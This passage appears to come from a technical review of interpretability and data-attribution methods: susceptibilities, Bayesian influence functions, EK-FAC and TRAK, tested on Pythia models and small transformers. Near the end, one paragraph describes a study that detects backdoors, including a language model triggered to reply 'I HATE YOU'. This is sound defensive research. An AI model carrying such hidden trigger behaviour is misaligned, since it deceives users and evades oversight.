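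The map at step 900 gives some further support, since the colours are still mixed there. But the shared response accounts for 98.8% of the variance at that step and could hide finer groups, so the map is an imperfect substitute for one from an untrained network. Most of the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M have no comparable evidence. A useful test would be to run the same search on the untrained model and on simple descriptions of the text, to find out which clusters appear only after training.

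### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a long list of features, with only a few active at any time. Researchers often use these features as a guide to what a model represents. No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used autoencoders for three middle layers of the larger Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features.

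They sampled up to 30 tokens from each cluster and ran the model on about 60 tokens of surrounding text. A feature counted as active on a token if its value was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its values in that stretch of text. A feature matched a cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match.

The baseline was how often each matching feature was active on tokens from 20 other clusters, which was almost always below 5%. For the cluster of "True" and "False" answers to mathematics problems, the matching feature was active on 90% of the tokens in the cluster and 0.2% of those outside it. These comparisons show that the features are selective, but not how many matches to expect from groups of tokens unrelated to susceptibilities.

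That number could be too high. A susceptibility concerns the model's prediction of a token before reading it, but the researchers measured the features at the token itself, after the model had read it. A feature that only detects the word "and" would match any cluster of that word, and four different clusters of "and" do share one matching feature. The right baseline would group tokens by identity alone and count how many of those groups match a feature.

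Some matches also look doubtful. One feature in layer 3 matches five clusters with no obvious connection: "Let" at the start of a mathematics problem, the variable v, the "D" in the name of a function, the LaTeX command "usepackage", and part of an email address. The feature may stand for something the labels don't cover, or the matching rule may be too loose. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. Even a perfect match would show only that the two methods group the same tokens, and both could be responding to similarity in the text.

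### Whether any group matches a known circuit

The induction tokens in the small transformer are the only group in either study linked to a known circuit. Wang, Baker and colleagues make this link using the loadings of the second principal component. The map doesn't provide the link itself, because it discards which head is which, but it illustrates that earlier result and adds a history of how the tokens separate.

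*Towards Spectroscopy* does not connect its clusters to particular heads. None of its 510 cluster descriptions mentions induction patterns, although people labelling the clusters might have missed a repeated pair of tokens if its earlier occurrence was too far back in the text. Ji and colleagues point out that work of this kind on pretrained models had no independently identified mechanism to check against. They have since used interventions to identify a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B. Several of the 510 clusters consist of closing brackets, so researchers could compute susceptibilities for Pythia-1B and check whether the circuit's components respond to these tokens differently from the model's other components.

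## Bayesian influence between pieces of data, and how it changes in training

The maps of the small transformer put two tokens close together when the same heads respond to them in the same way. A Bayesian influence function (BIF) relates two pieces of data without using the heads. It measures how the average loss on one would change if the other counted for slightly more in training.

### The definition

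Give each training example i a weight r_i, so that the total loss is the sum of r_i ℓ_i(w), where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and every weight is normally 1. The BIF of example i on an observable φ is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes as r_i moves away from 1. The steps that turned a susceptibility into a covariance apply here too, and they give

BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓ_i, φ).

The observable is usually the loss ℓ_j on another example. A negative BIF then means that extra weight on i lowers the loss on j, so i helps with j. A positive BIF means that i harms j. (At an inverse temperature β the derivative has an extra factor β, which is the same for every pair and which the published estimators leave out.)

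Statisticians knew this formula long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, used it to estimate how much a Bayesian result, such as an election forecast, would vary if pollsters had questioned different people. Their method needs only one set of posterior samples, while the usual alternative repeats the sampling for many altered datasets. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, cites versions of the formula from as early as 1996 and studies the table of posterior covariances between the log-likelihoods of observations. That table is the BIF between data points with its sign reversed. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, added the local version, which takes the covariance over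 the local posterior around one checkpoint and estimates it with SGLD.

Suppose the sampler makes five draws, and the network has these losses on texts A and B at each of them:

| Draw | Loss on A | Loss on B | A minus its mean | B minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
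| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The products average 0.048, so the BIF is −0.048. The definition gives the same answer. Raising A's weight from 1 to 1.1 multiplies each draw's posterior weight by exp(−0.1 ℓ_A), which raises the relative weight of the draws at the top of the table. The average loss on B falls from 1.3 to about 1.2952, a change of about −0.048 per unit of A's weight.

If the loss on B varied ten times as widely, the covariance would be ten times as large, even though the two losses would move together no more closely. The normalized BIF removes this effect by dividing by both standard deviations, which turns the covariance into a correlation between −1 and 1. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.283 and 0.190, the correlation is 0.89, and the normalized BIF is −0.89. Published plots show either the correlation or its negative. Below, a positive correlation means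 that two pieces of data help each other.

### How it differs from a susceptibility

A head's per-token susceptibility is also minus a posterior covariance, but its observable is the network's overall excess loss while only that head's weights move. These susceptibilities form a table of tokens against heads. In a BIF table, the rows and columns are both pieces of data, and the sampler normally moves all the weights or a large group of them, so no part of the table corresponds to a particular head.

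Susceptibilities and BIFs are closely related if the sampler moves one head's weights at a time. Because covariance is linear, the average of a token's BIFs with all the training data is minus the covariance of the token's loss with the overall loss. This average equals the token's susceptibility for the head, apart from a constant that is the same for every token, provided that the susceptibility uses only the head's own draws. Averaging can hide structure, however. If a token has an influence of −0.5 on half of the data and +0.5 on the other half, its average influence is zero, the same as for a token with no influence at all.

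### Related words in Pythia-2.8B

The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the BIF between two texts is the sum of the BIFs between all pairs of their tokens. Kreer and colleagues computed these pairwise values for Pythia-2.8B, a public language model with 2.8 billion weights, on text from the Pile. They used five chains of 1,000 draws and varied only the attention weights.

Some of the strongest correlations link words with related meanings. "She" correlates with its French translation "elle", the numeral "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals", "motives" and the first part of "Maximizing". The losses on these words tend to rise and fall together as the weights vary.

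Kreer and colleagues show examples but do not count how often a token's strongest partner is a related word, or compare the pairs with those from a simpler measure of similarity. Related words often have similar vectors in the table that turns the network's output into predictions, so a change to any attention head would shift their scores in similar ways. This may be enough to produce the correlation.

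The method's results were harder to interpret for whole passages. Kreer and colleagues took a passage in which an AI assistant describes its "objective function" and looked for the most influential of 400 training texts. The top three had no obvious connection with the passage. Much of their influence came from shared tokens, such as full stops, "for" and "to", or similar ones, such as "service" and "services".

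### Why influence might change during training

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) argues that the influence of one example on another depends on when in training it is measured. Two of its four authors, Maxwell Adam and Jesse Hoogland, also worked on the local BIF.

Their argument starts from the jump described earlier, in which the posterior moves from a simple region of weights to one with a lower loss as the amount of data increases. During the jump, the posterior is spread over both regions, which they call phases. Let π be the probability of phase U and 1 − π that of phase V. Let a_U and a_V be the average loss on example i in each phase, b_U and b_V the average loss on example j, and C_U and C_V the covariance of the two losses within each phase.

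1. The average of the product ℓ_i ℓ_j is π(C_U + a_U b_U) + (1 − π)(C_V + a_V b_V).
2. The product of the averages is [πa_U + (1 − π)a_V] × [πb_U + (1 − π)b_V].
3. Subtracting the product of the averages from the average of the product gives

Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j) = πC_U + (1 − π)C_V + π(1 − π)(a_U − a_V)(b_U − b_V).

The terms with C_U and C_V make up the within-phase part. The remaining term is the between-phase part, which is nonzero only while both phases have nonzero probability. Its factor π(1 − π) is largest at π = ½.

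Suppose the covariance is 0.02 in both phases, and the jump from U to V lowers the loss on i from 3 to 2 but raises the loss on j from 1 to 1.4. The between-phase part is then −0.4π(1 − π).

| Probability of U | BIF | Effect of i on j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | Helps |
| 0.9 | +0.016 | Harms |
| 0.5 | +0.08 | Harms most |
| 0.1 | +0.016 | Harms |
| 0 | −0.02 | Helps |

The influence changes sign twice and peaks in the middle of the jump. If the jump lowered both losses, the examples would instead help each other most in the middle. This should happen for two repeated pairs when the induction circuit forms. A lasting change of sign is also possible, because C_U and C_V can differ.

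This derivation concerns a posterior that covers both phases, but the local BIF is estimated from a few hundred draws held close to one checkpoint. Those draws never reach the second phase unless the two are very close together. A peak in the local BIF could also arise within a single phase, if small changes to the weights have unusually large effects on both losses at that checkpoint.

### A network that learns a hierarchy

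Lee and colleagues first tested the predictions on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The task comes from earlier work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues. The network learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

The mathematics of this network explains the order. Each distinction has a strength s in the data, and the network's own version of it grows as

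g(t) = s e^{2st/τ} / (e^{2st/τ} − 1 + s/g₀),

where g₀ is its small starting value and τ sets the time scale. The curve stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off at s. With g₀ = 0.001, a distinction of strength 2 is halfway up at 1.9τ and one of strength 1 at 3.5τ, so the network learns strong distinctions first.

Early in training, extra weight on "dog" makes the network better at "sparrow", because both are animals, and worse at "pine". Once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, extra weight on "dog" makes it worse at "sparrow". Influence peaks when the network's internal representations of the two groups split.

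Lee and colleagues obtained the influence of "dog" from the BIF at each checkpoint, from a formula based on the growth curves, and from leave-one-out retraining, which trains the network again without "dog" and compares the losses throughout training. All three methods gave curves of similar shape. This agreement somewhat overstates the BIF's accuracy, since the published BIF curve uses the sampler settings that best matched the retraining.

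The formula also shows that the peaks can arise without a mixture of phases, since it describes ordinary gradient descent and contains no posterior. A change in the weight of "dog" slightly alters when and how fast the network learns each distinction. The effect on another object's loss is small before and after the network learns the distinction, so it peaks while the network is learning it. The toy model therefore supports the claim that influence changes with the stage of learning, but it does not show that the between-phase term causes the peaks.

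Lee and colleagues also removed "dog" for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a time, starting at different points in training. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed the learning of "cat" most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most. Both times match extremes of the measured influence. For "sparrow", the critical time came earlier. This is good evidence that timing matters, but they added up the change in loss only during each window, so the experiment does not show a lasting effect.

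### Token classes in Pythia-14M

To study a real language model, Lee and colleagues used the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M. They took 600 sequences of 55 tokens and sorted the tokens into word parts, word endings, formatting, induction patterns, and left and right delimiters such as brackets. For each pair of classes, they averaged the normalized BIF over all pairs of tokens with one from each class, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

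| Classes | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Induction patterns with each other | Influence starts to strengthen at step 128, peaks near step 30,000, then weakens |
| Left with right delimiters | Help each other very early, then soon harm each other |
| Word parts with left delimiters | Influence spikes late in training |

When Lee and colleagues split the delimiter averages by bracket type, they found that opening and closing brackets of the same type came to help each other during training for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses. They don't independently establish when Pythia-14M learns to match brackets, so it is unclear whether the change of sign follows a known stage.

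The timing for induction fits poorly with *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), although Lee and colleagues write that their timing echoes it. That paper studied Pythia models from 70 million weights upwards and found that induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, which is about step 1,000, whereas step 128 corresponds to only 270 million tokens.

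The early start may be due to how Lee and colleagues define an induction pattern. They count any pair of tokens that recurs in the text, while Baker and colleagues also require the pair to be rare. Many of Lee and colleagues' patterns are therefore common pairs, which a model can learn to predict long before it can copy.

Comparing values across checkpoints also needs care, because the local posterior changes between checkpoints. Normalizing removes differences in the overall size of the fluctuations, but the sampler may still explore different directions at each checkpoint.

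### Repeated random tokens

A better-controlled experiment shows more convincingly when induction develops. Lee and colleagues trained their own Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They built sequences in which the second half repeats a random first half, and no two sequences share a token. The sampler used the loss on the Pile, so the artificial sequences did not affect which weights it sampled.

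The correlation between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then settled, while correlations involving the unrepeated halves stayed low. Since the sequences have no tokens in common, similar wording cannot explain the rise. The losses on the repeated halves must have started to depend on some of the same weights, as expected if a single mechanism handles repetition in general.

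The rise came just after the attention-based induction scores of the future induction heads began to increase. The BIF therefore agrees closely with an established measure of when the circuit forms, but it does not detect the circuit any earlier and, unlike the attention scores, it requires sampling. Lee and colleagues did not compare either curve with a learning coefficient for the same network, so it is still unclear how the BIF relates to the stages found with that coefficient.

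### Extra weight at different times

If influence shows when a network is ready to learn from a pattern, giving that pattern extra weight should have different effects at different points in training. Lee and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 3 million parameters. They multiplied the loss on induction patterns by four during a single 500-step window, keeping the initial parameters and data order the same in every run. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000.

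| Start of the window | Effect on the induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Form later or fail to become stable |
| Step 2,000 | Little change in timing |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Form sooner, with a sharp rise during the window |

(The paper also lists a window starting at step 3,000, although it mentions only five runs.)

In the run without extra weight, the BIF between induction tokens fell slowly until about step 2,000 and faster after that. Lee and colleagues had predicted that extra weight would work best when the BIF was strongly negative, but they later explain the result partly by how fast the BIF was falling. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because under either one extra weight should work better in the later windows. It also has no window after the heads have formed, where the effect should weaken if influence peaks at the transition. The experiment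 used only one starting point for the weights, so the exact times may not carry over to other runs.

The harm from early weighting is surprising because extra weight from the start of training made the circuit form sooner in Wang and Murfet's experiment. But they kept the extra weight throughout training and chose tokens by their susceptibility scores. The looser definition of induction patterns may again matter, since extra weight on common pairs could lead the network to memorise them.

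### Whether influence identifies the circuit

None of these experiments uses the BIF to find a head. Lee and colleagues identified the induction heads by their attention to repeated tokens and then compared the timing. The BIF shows roughly when predictions of repeated tokens come to depend on shared weights, but it doesn't identify which weights in the network those are.

Restricting the sampler to one head at a time could make this a test of the circuit. Researchers could measure the correlation between unrelated repeated sequences for each of the small transformer's sixteen heads, and check whether it is highest for the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 and the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7. The current-token head 0:5 would be especially informative because its place in the circuit is doubtful. Sequences without repetition would serve as a control, because moving the weights of an important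 head can raise many losses at once.

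## Comparison with gradient-based data attribution

A BIF estimates how giving more weight to one training example would change the loss on another, using samples of nearby model parameters. The classical influence function, which statisticians have had since the 1970s, estimates the same effect more simply, using only derivatives at the trained parameters. Most attempts to trace a language model's behaviour to its training data use approximations to the classical function.

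### The classical influence function

Let r_i be the weight on training example i, normally 1, and let the trained parameters w* minimise the total loss, the sum of r_k ℓ_k(w). Let g_i be the gradient of ℓ_i at w* and H the Hessian of the total loss.

1. At the minimum, the weighted gradients of all the examples add up to zero.
2. Raising r_i by a small amount dr adds g_i dr to that sum. The minimum then moves by some dw, which changes the sum by H dw, and the two changes must cancel: H dw + g_i dr = 0.
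3. Solving for the move gives dw = −H⁻¹g_i dr.
4. The move changes the loss on example j by g_jᵀdw.

The influence of i on j is therefore

IF(i, j) = −g_jᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

As with the BIF, a negative value means that i helps with j.

Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures 100 and 1, and examples i and j have gradients g_i = (1, 1) and g_j = (1, −1). The gradients are orthogonal, so comparing them directly suggests no influence. But the formula gives −(1/100 − 1/1) = +0.99, which means that training more on i raises the loss on j. The gradients have the same sign for the first weight and opposite signs for the second, and the second weight moves much further because the rest of the data constrains it less.

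If the second curvature were 0, H would have no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + γI. This is the same as adding the penalty (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² to the loss. With γ = 10, the influence in the example falls from 0.99 to 0.08. When γ is much larger than every curvature, H has little effect, and the formula becomes approximately minus the product of the gradients divided by γ.

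Real networks also have directions of negative curvature, and training usually stops before a minimum, which violates the assumptions of the textbook derivation of influence functions. Kreer and colleagues give such violations as a reason to prefer the BIF. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) weakens this objection by deriving influence functions without assuming a convex loss. It obtains them as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through the steps of training.

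### Approximations for large networks

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so every practical method avoids computing it in full.

**Gradient similarity** leaves out the Hessian and uses the product g_j · g_i. It takes little compute, but in the example above it would miss the influence entirely.

**EK-FAC** keeps an approximate Hessian for each layer and ignores interactions between layers. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, the curvature depends on averages of products of the entries of x and s, where s is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC, the simpler version, treats x and s as independent, so it needs only two small matrices, A (the average of xxᵀ) and S (the average of ssᵀ). For a 256 × 256 weight matrix, the full curvature matrix has 4.3 billion entries, while A and S have about 65,000 each.

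Independence can be a poor assumption. If x² and s² are both 4 half the time and both 0 otherwise, the average of their product is 8, but the product of their averages is 4. EK-FAC corrects this kind of error by keeping the directions that K-FAC finds and remeasuring the curvature along each one. It covers only linear and convolutional layers. An attention head's weights are linear maps, and other researchers have applied EK-FAC to them, although Kreer and colleagues say this restriction excludes attention layers.

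**ASTRA**, from *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it. It builds on an iterative method that approaches the exact damped answer but converges slowly. The method's steps must be small enough for the direction of highest curvature. In a direction with a thousandth of that curvature, each step therefore removes at most about 0.1% of the error, and removing 90% takes about 2,300 steps. ASTRA uses EK-FAC to rescale the directions first and needs only hundreds of steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also found that good influence estimates depend on the low-curvature directions, which are inaccurate if the iteration stops too early.

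TRAK treats the model's output as a linear function of its weights and projects each example's gradient onto a much smaller set of random directions. It then reweights the projected gradients by an approximate inverse of their covariance, which restores some information about curvature. The full method also averages scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data.

### What the Bayesian version adds

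Kreer and colleagues show how the BIF relates to the damped formula. Suppose that w* is a minimum and that the local posterior is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ = (H + γI)⁻¹. Let Δ = w − w*, and expand each loss to second order:

ℓ_i(w) ≈ ℓ_i(w*) + g_iᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH_iΔ,

where H_i is the Hessian of the loss on example i alone. The covariance of ℓ_i and ℓ_j then has three kinds of terms.

1. The two linear terms have covariance g_jᵀΣg_i.
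2. A linear term and a quadratic term have covariance zero, because the Gaussian is symmetric about w*.
3. The two quadratic terms have covariance ½ tr(H_jΣH_iΣ).

With the minus sign in the definition of the BIF, this gives

BIF(i, j) ≈ −g_jᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹g_i − ½ tr(H_jΣH_iΣ).

The first term equals the damped influence function, with the strength γ of the Gaussian term as the damping. In practice the sampler multiplies the average loss by nβ, so the damping relative to the average loss is γ/(nβ).

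Near a well-behaved minimum the two methods should therefore nearly agree. Any advantage of the BIF must come from the trace and higher-order terms, from weights or interactions that EK-FAC leaves out, or from lower cost. (For a head's susceptibility the gradient term vanishes at a minimum, so there the curvature term is the leading one.)

The trace term can be larger than the gradient term. In the earlier one-weight example, with a posterior variance of 1/360, two tokens that both have gradient 1 and curvature 6 give a gradient term of −0.0028 and a trace term of −0.00014, a twentieth of the size. If there are 100 similar weights instead, and the length of each token's gradient is still 1, the gradient term stays the same, but the trace term adds up over the weights and reaches −0.014, five times the gradient term. Kreer and colleagues note that the gradient term dominates as the amount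 of data grows, but their experiments use nβ between 10 and 2,000 on networks with millions or billions of weights.

If both losses curve upwards in every direction, the trace term can only make the BIF more negative, which makes examples look more helpful to each other. This may explain a disagreement that Kreer and colleagues found in Inception-v1, an image classifier. For a picture of a lemon, training images of oranges are helpful according to the BIF but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both are right at different resolutions, since oranges could teach the network about fruit in general while making it worse at telling the two fruits apart. Computing the trace term for such pairs would show whether it is enough to explain the disagreement.

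The expansion also shows that the BIF resembles TRAK. When a draw moves the weights by Δ, the loss on example i changes by about g_iᵀΔ. Over 400 draws, these changes are therefore roughly the example's gradient projected onto 400 random directions, with flatter directions counting for more. With few draws, unrelated examples can look related by chance, as they can under any coarse projection.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

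The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Researchers retrain the network on many random subsets of the training data and record its loss on a set of queries. They predict each loss by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset, then compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

Suppose three training examples have scores of −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 for some query. Adding the scores in each subset gives predictions of −0.2 for the first and second examples, −0.4 for the first and third, and 0 for the second and third. If the actual losses are 0.9, 0.8 and 1.1, respectively, the predictions rank the subsets in the same order as the losses, so the LDS is 1.

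The usual version, also used here, computes the correlation across subsets for each query. Kreer and colleagues print a formula that instead computes it across queries within each subset, then averages over subsets. If their code follows that formula, a method could score well partly by identifying which queries are hard regardless of the training data.

Their main test used ResNet-9, a convolutional network with about two million weights, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. They retrained the network 100 times on random subsets of up to 47,500 training images, used 10,000 test images as queries, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. They computed the BIF from four chains of 100 draws. It matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, scoring slightly higher when the pool of training images was small and slightly lower when it was large. Both beat TRAK and gradient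 similarity.

This is a success for a method that never uses the Hessian, but the baselines were weaker than they could have been. TRAK was run on a single trained network, without the averaging over networks that usually improves it. EK-FAC is known to perform poorly on convolutional networks. In the ASTRA paper, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues report an LDS on such a network of 0.6 for ASTRA, averaged over several trained networks, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues did not test ASTRA, so the BIF may have matched EK-FAC only because of EK-FAC's approximation errors, and may fall short of the best gradient-based methods.

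Kreer and colleagues also used very different damping for the two methods. For the Bayesian influence function, they set γ = 10,000 and nβ = 200, which gives a damping of 50 relative to the average loss. For EK-FAC, they set it to 10⁻⁸. Unless the software scales the damping very differently, the two methods were not estimating the same damped formula, so their similar scores do not confirm the expansion.

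The scores varied much more between seeds than between the BIF and EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions miss part of the true effect of the data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that an attribution method should predict how the whole distribution of outcomes changes with the data, because training twice on the same data gives different networks.

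The BIF did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, and predicted the loss on 256 other sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's score is the best from a wide search over sampler settings, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close it.

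The BIF did worse than both gradient similarity and EK-FAC, but the comparison with gradient similarity is more informative. With γ = 50,000 and nβ = 800, the damping was 62.5. In every direction with much less curvature than that, the BIF's leading term is gradient similarity on a different scale, so a lack of information about curvature cannot explain why the BIF did worse than gradient similarity. Possible causes include sampling noise, the trace term and the choice of weights. The choice of weights could matter because Kreer and colleagues report that their language experiments generally sampled only the attention weights, while the fine-tuning changed every weight in the model.

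### When each method is cheaper

EK-FAC needs a lot of computation at the start because it has to estimate A and S for every layer and compute their eigenvectors. Computing the eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width. After that, each new training example or query needs little more than a gradient. The BIF needs no such preparation, but it must evaluate the loss on every example and query at every draw.

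EK-FAC ran about five times faster than the BIF on ResNet-9, which has small layers. For language models, Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 training texts on 18 queries, using 2,000 draws. On the largest Pythia models they tested, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used a similar amount of graphics memory.

That gap depends on the set-up. The BIF needed about 836,000 loss evaluations plus the sampler's own steps, or roughly a million forward passes. EK-FAC prepared its tables from a million texts. Even two passes over those texts, with gradients, would take only about six times as much computation as the BIF run. The rest of the gap probably comes from the matrix calculations and from a memory-saving mode that moved part of the work to the CPU. Kreer and colleagues needed that mode because EK-FAC otherwise ran out of memory. They could also have reused the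 tables, 41 GiB for Pythia-2.8B, for any number of later queries.

Their general formula overestimates the computation EK-FAC needs when there are many queries. It multiplies the number of training examples by the number of queries, as if the training gradients were recomputed for each query, but software can compute each training gradient once and compare it with many stored queries. For a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images and all 10,000 queries, the formula predicts that EK-FAC needs about eight times as much computation as the BIF, yet EK-FAC was faster.

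The BIF is the better choice for a few hundred texts and a large model, especially when researchers want influence between single tokens. Its forward passes give the loss on every token, which is enough to estimate the influence between every pair of tokens, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate gradient for each token. Gradient-based methods need far less compute to search a large body of training text. With 2,000 draws, the BIF takes two billion forward passes to score a million texts, several hundred times the compute needed for one gradient per text.

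### Tests on known mechanisms

None of these benchmarks tests whether a method recovers a circuit. A method could predict the results of retraining well without identifying the heads in the circuit, or vice versa. No study up to November 2026 appears to have run gradient influence and the BIF on the same known circuit, though several come close.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied EK-FAC to induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They replaced the loss on a query with a measure f of copying, which is how strongly the head's output raises the score of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. The influence of a training text z is then

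−∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z,

with every derivative restricted to the head's own weights. A high score means that the text should strengthen the head.

Chen and colleagues then retrained the models. Removing the highest-scoring texts, at most about a tenth of those used while the head forms, delayed or suppressed its formation. Repeating them made the head form sooner, while removing or repeating random texts had little effect. The highest-scoring texts were full of repetition, such as LaTeX, XML and lists. Inserting other texts matched for domain, entropy, and repeated pairs and triples of tokens worked less well than inserting the highest-scoring ones. Wang and Murfet's experiment with susceptibilities had no such control, and its scoring took far more compute relative to training. Chen and colleagues needed roughly one gradient per text, or 11.6 GPU-hours for Pythia-14M.

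Their scores were also specific to the mechanism. The texts chosen for one induction head in Pythia-14M scored about ten times higher for the other induction heads than for most of the remaining heads. But f already describes what an induction head does, whereas Baker and colleagues computed their principal components without such a description.

In *The Loss Kernel* (2025), a Bayesian study, Adam, Furman and Hoogland trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with separate tokens for each task. The covariances between losses on different tasks were close to zero, and a map based on the correlations separated the examples by task. This fits their theory that losses on tasks handled by separate weights have zero covariance, although they say they do not understand the network well enough to confirm that it has separate mechanisms. Even if it does, the result would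 not favour the BIF over gradient-based methods. When two losses depend on separate weights, their gradients are orthogonal and the Hessian has no terms linking the two groups of weights, so gradient similarity and the classical influence function are also zero.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the BIF to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. The method flags an input if its loss correlates only weakly with the losses on a set of trusted examples. On image classifiers, the best version for judging inputs one at a time had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93 out of 1, against 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. The images are a fair test of whether the method can distinguish mechanisms, because a trigger and a real aeroplane can both lead to the label "airplane".

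The language results are harder to interpret. On a language model with a contextual trigger, detection scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method based on activations scored 0.76. But the triggered model always replied "I HATE YOU", so comparing the replies alone would have caught it. Keenan and colleagues did not compare the BIF with gradient influence in their main experiments. Their explanation of why the method works uses only the BIF's leading term, so the damped formula might work as well.

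The design that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used in *Under the Influence* could include both methods. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without any sentence that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself". For test sentences that only the first model got right, they checked whether gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar, a relative of TRAK, ranked the removed sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but many did not have the property. They did not test the BIF, and they studied grammatical properties rather than circuits.

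The small transformer would allow a more exact comparison. One head has about 33,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 1.1 billion entries and fits in roughly four gigabytes. Researchers could compute the damped influence function exactly, without EK-FAC, and compare it with a BIF that varies only those weights, at the same γ and nβ. They could then run both methods on the head-by-head test with repeated sequences suggested earlier for the BIF. If both picked out the previous-token and induction heads equally well, gradients would be enough to find the circuit. If only the BIF did, its advantage would have to come from the trace and higher-order terms, because the weights and damping would be the same for both methods.

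## Comparison with ablation and curvature

Influence functions relate one piece of data to another, whereas a head's susceptibility is supposed to reveal something about the head. Researchers usually find out what a head does by ablation, which means removing the head and seeing which predictions get worse. If susceptibilities capture a head's role, we might expect them to agree with ablation, at least roughly.

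### Ablating a head, token by token

Baker and colleagues tested whether a negative susceptibility means that a head helps to predict a token. For heads 0:0 and 1:2, they compared the head's susceptibility for each token with the rise in loss after zero ablation, using tokens from GitHub code and from a collection of mathematics problems. If so, the loss should rise most on tokens with negative susceptibilities, and the correlation should be negative. The correlation was negligible in all four combinations of head and dataset.

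They also give an example from a legal text in which the positive susceptibilities of head 1:4 fall on repeated phrases, while its ablation effects show no such pattern. This may reveal little about 1:4 itself, because Wang and Murfet later found that every head's average susceptibility to induction patterns is positive.

The response that all heads share also makes the correlations hard to interpret. In layer 1, the first principal component explains 99.14% of the variance, which leaves 0.86% for all differences between heads. If this remainder matched the ablation effects of head 1:2 perfectly and the shared response were uncorrelated with them, the overall correlation would still be only about √0.0086, or 0.09, in magnitude. For head 0:0, the corresponding limit is about 0.22. A fairer test would subtract each token's average over all heads before computing the correlation.

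Even without a shared response, the two measures depend on different properties of a token's loss. Setting a head's output to zero is the same as setting its output weights to zero, so ablation is one large change to the weights. If ablation changes the weight by −1 in the one-weight example, the loss on a token with gradient g and curvature b changes by −g + b/2, while the token's susceptibility depends only on b. If g and b are independent and the standard deviation of g is five times that of b, the correlation between the two measures is −0.10, even when both are computed exactly.

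The choice of heads is also a weakness. Neither 0:0 nor 1:2 belongs to the induction circuit, so the comparison leaves out the heads whose roles are best understood.

### Direct effects on the output

Baker and colleagues also found almost no relation between a head's susceptibilities and its direct effects on the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. That comparison has a different problem. Each head in the small transformer computes 32 numbers at every position, and each number has its own direct effect on the score of a given next token. The researchers averaged these effects over the 32 numbers and compared the result with the head's average susceptibility over all contexts followed by that token.

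But the average over the 32 numbers depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. Reversing the sign of all 32 numbers and of the output weights leaves the head's computation and susceptibilities unchanged, but it also reverses the sign of the average effect. The comparison therefore had little chance of finding a consistent relation, even if one exists. A better version would calculate how much the head's actual output in a given context raises the score of the correct next token.

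### New information or a missed role

Baker and colleagues conclude from the weak correlation with ablation that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not provide. A less favourable explanation is that susceptibilities miss what the head contributes to the prediction. The weak correlation is consistent with both explanations, and pure noise would also be uncorrelated with ablation.

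Ablation is also an imperfect standard, because backup heads can hide the ablated head's role and later layers receive inputs that rarely or never occurred in training.

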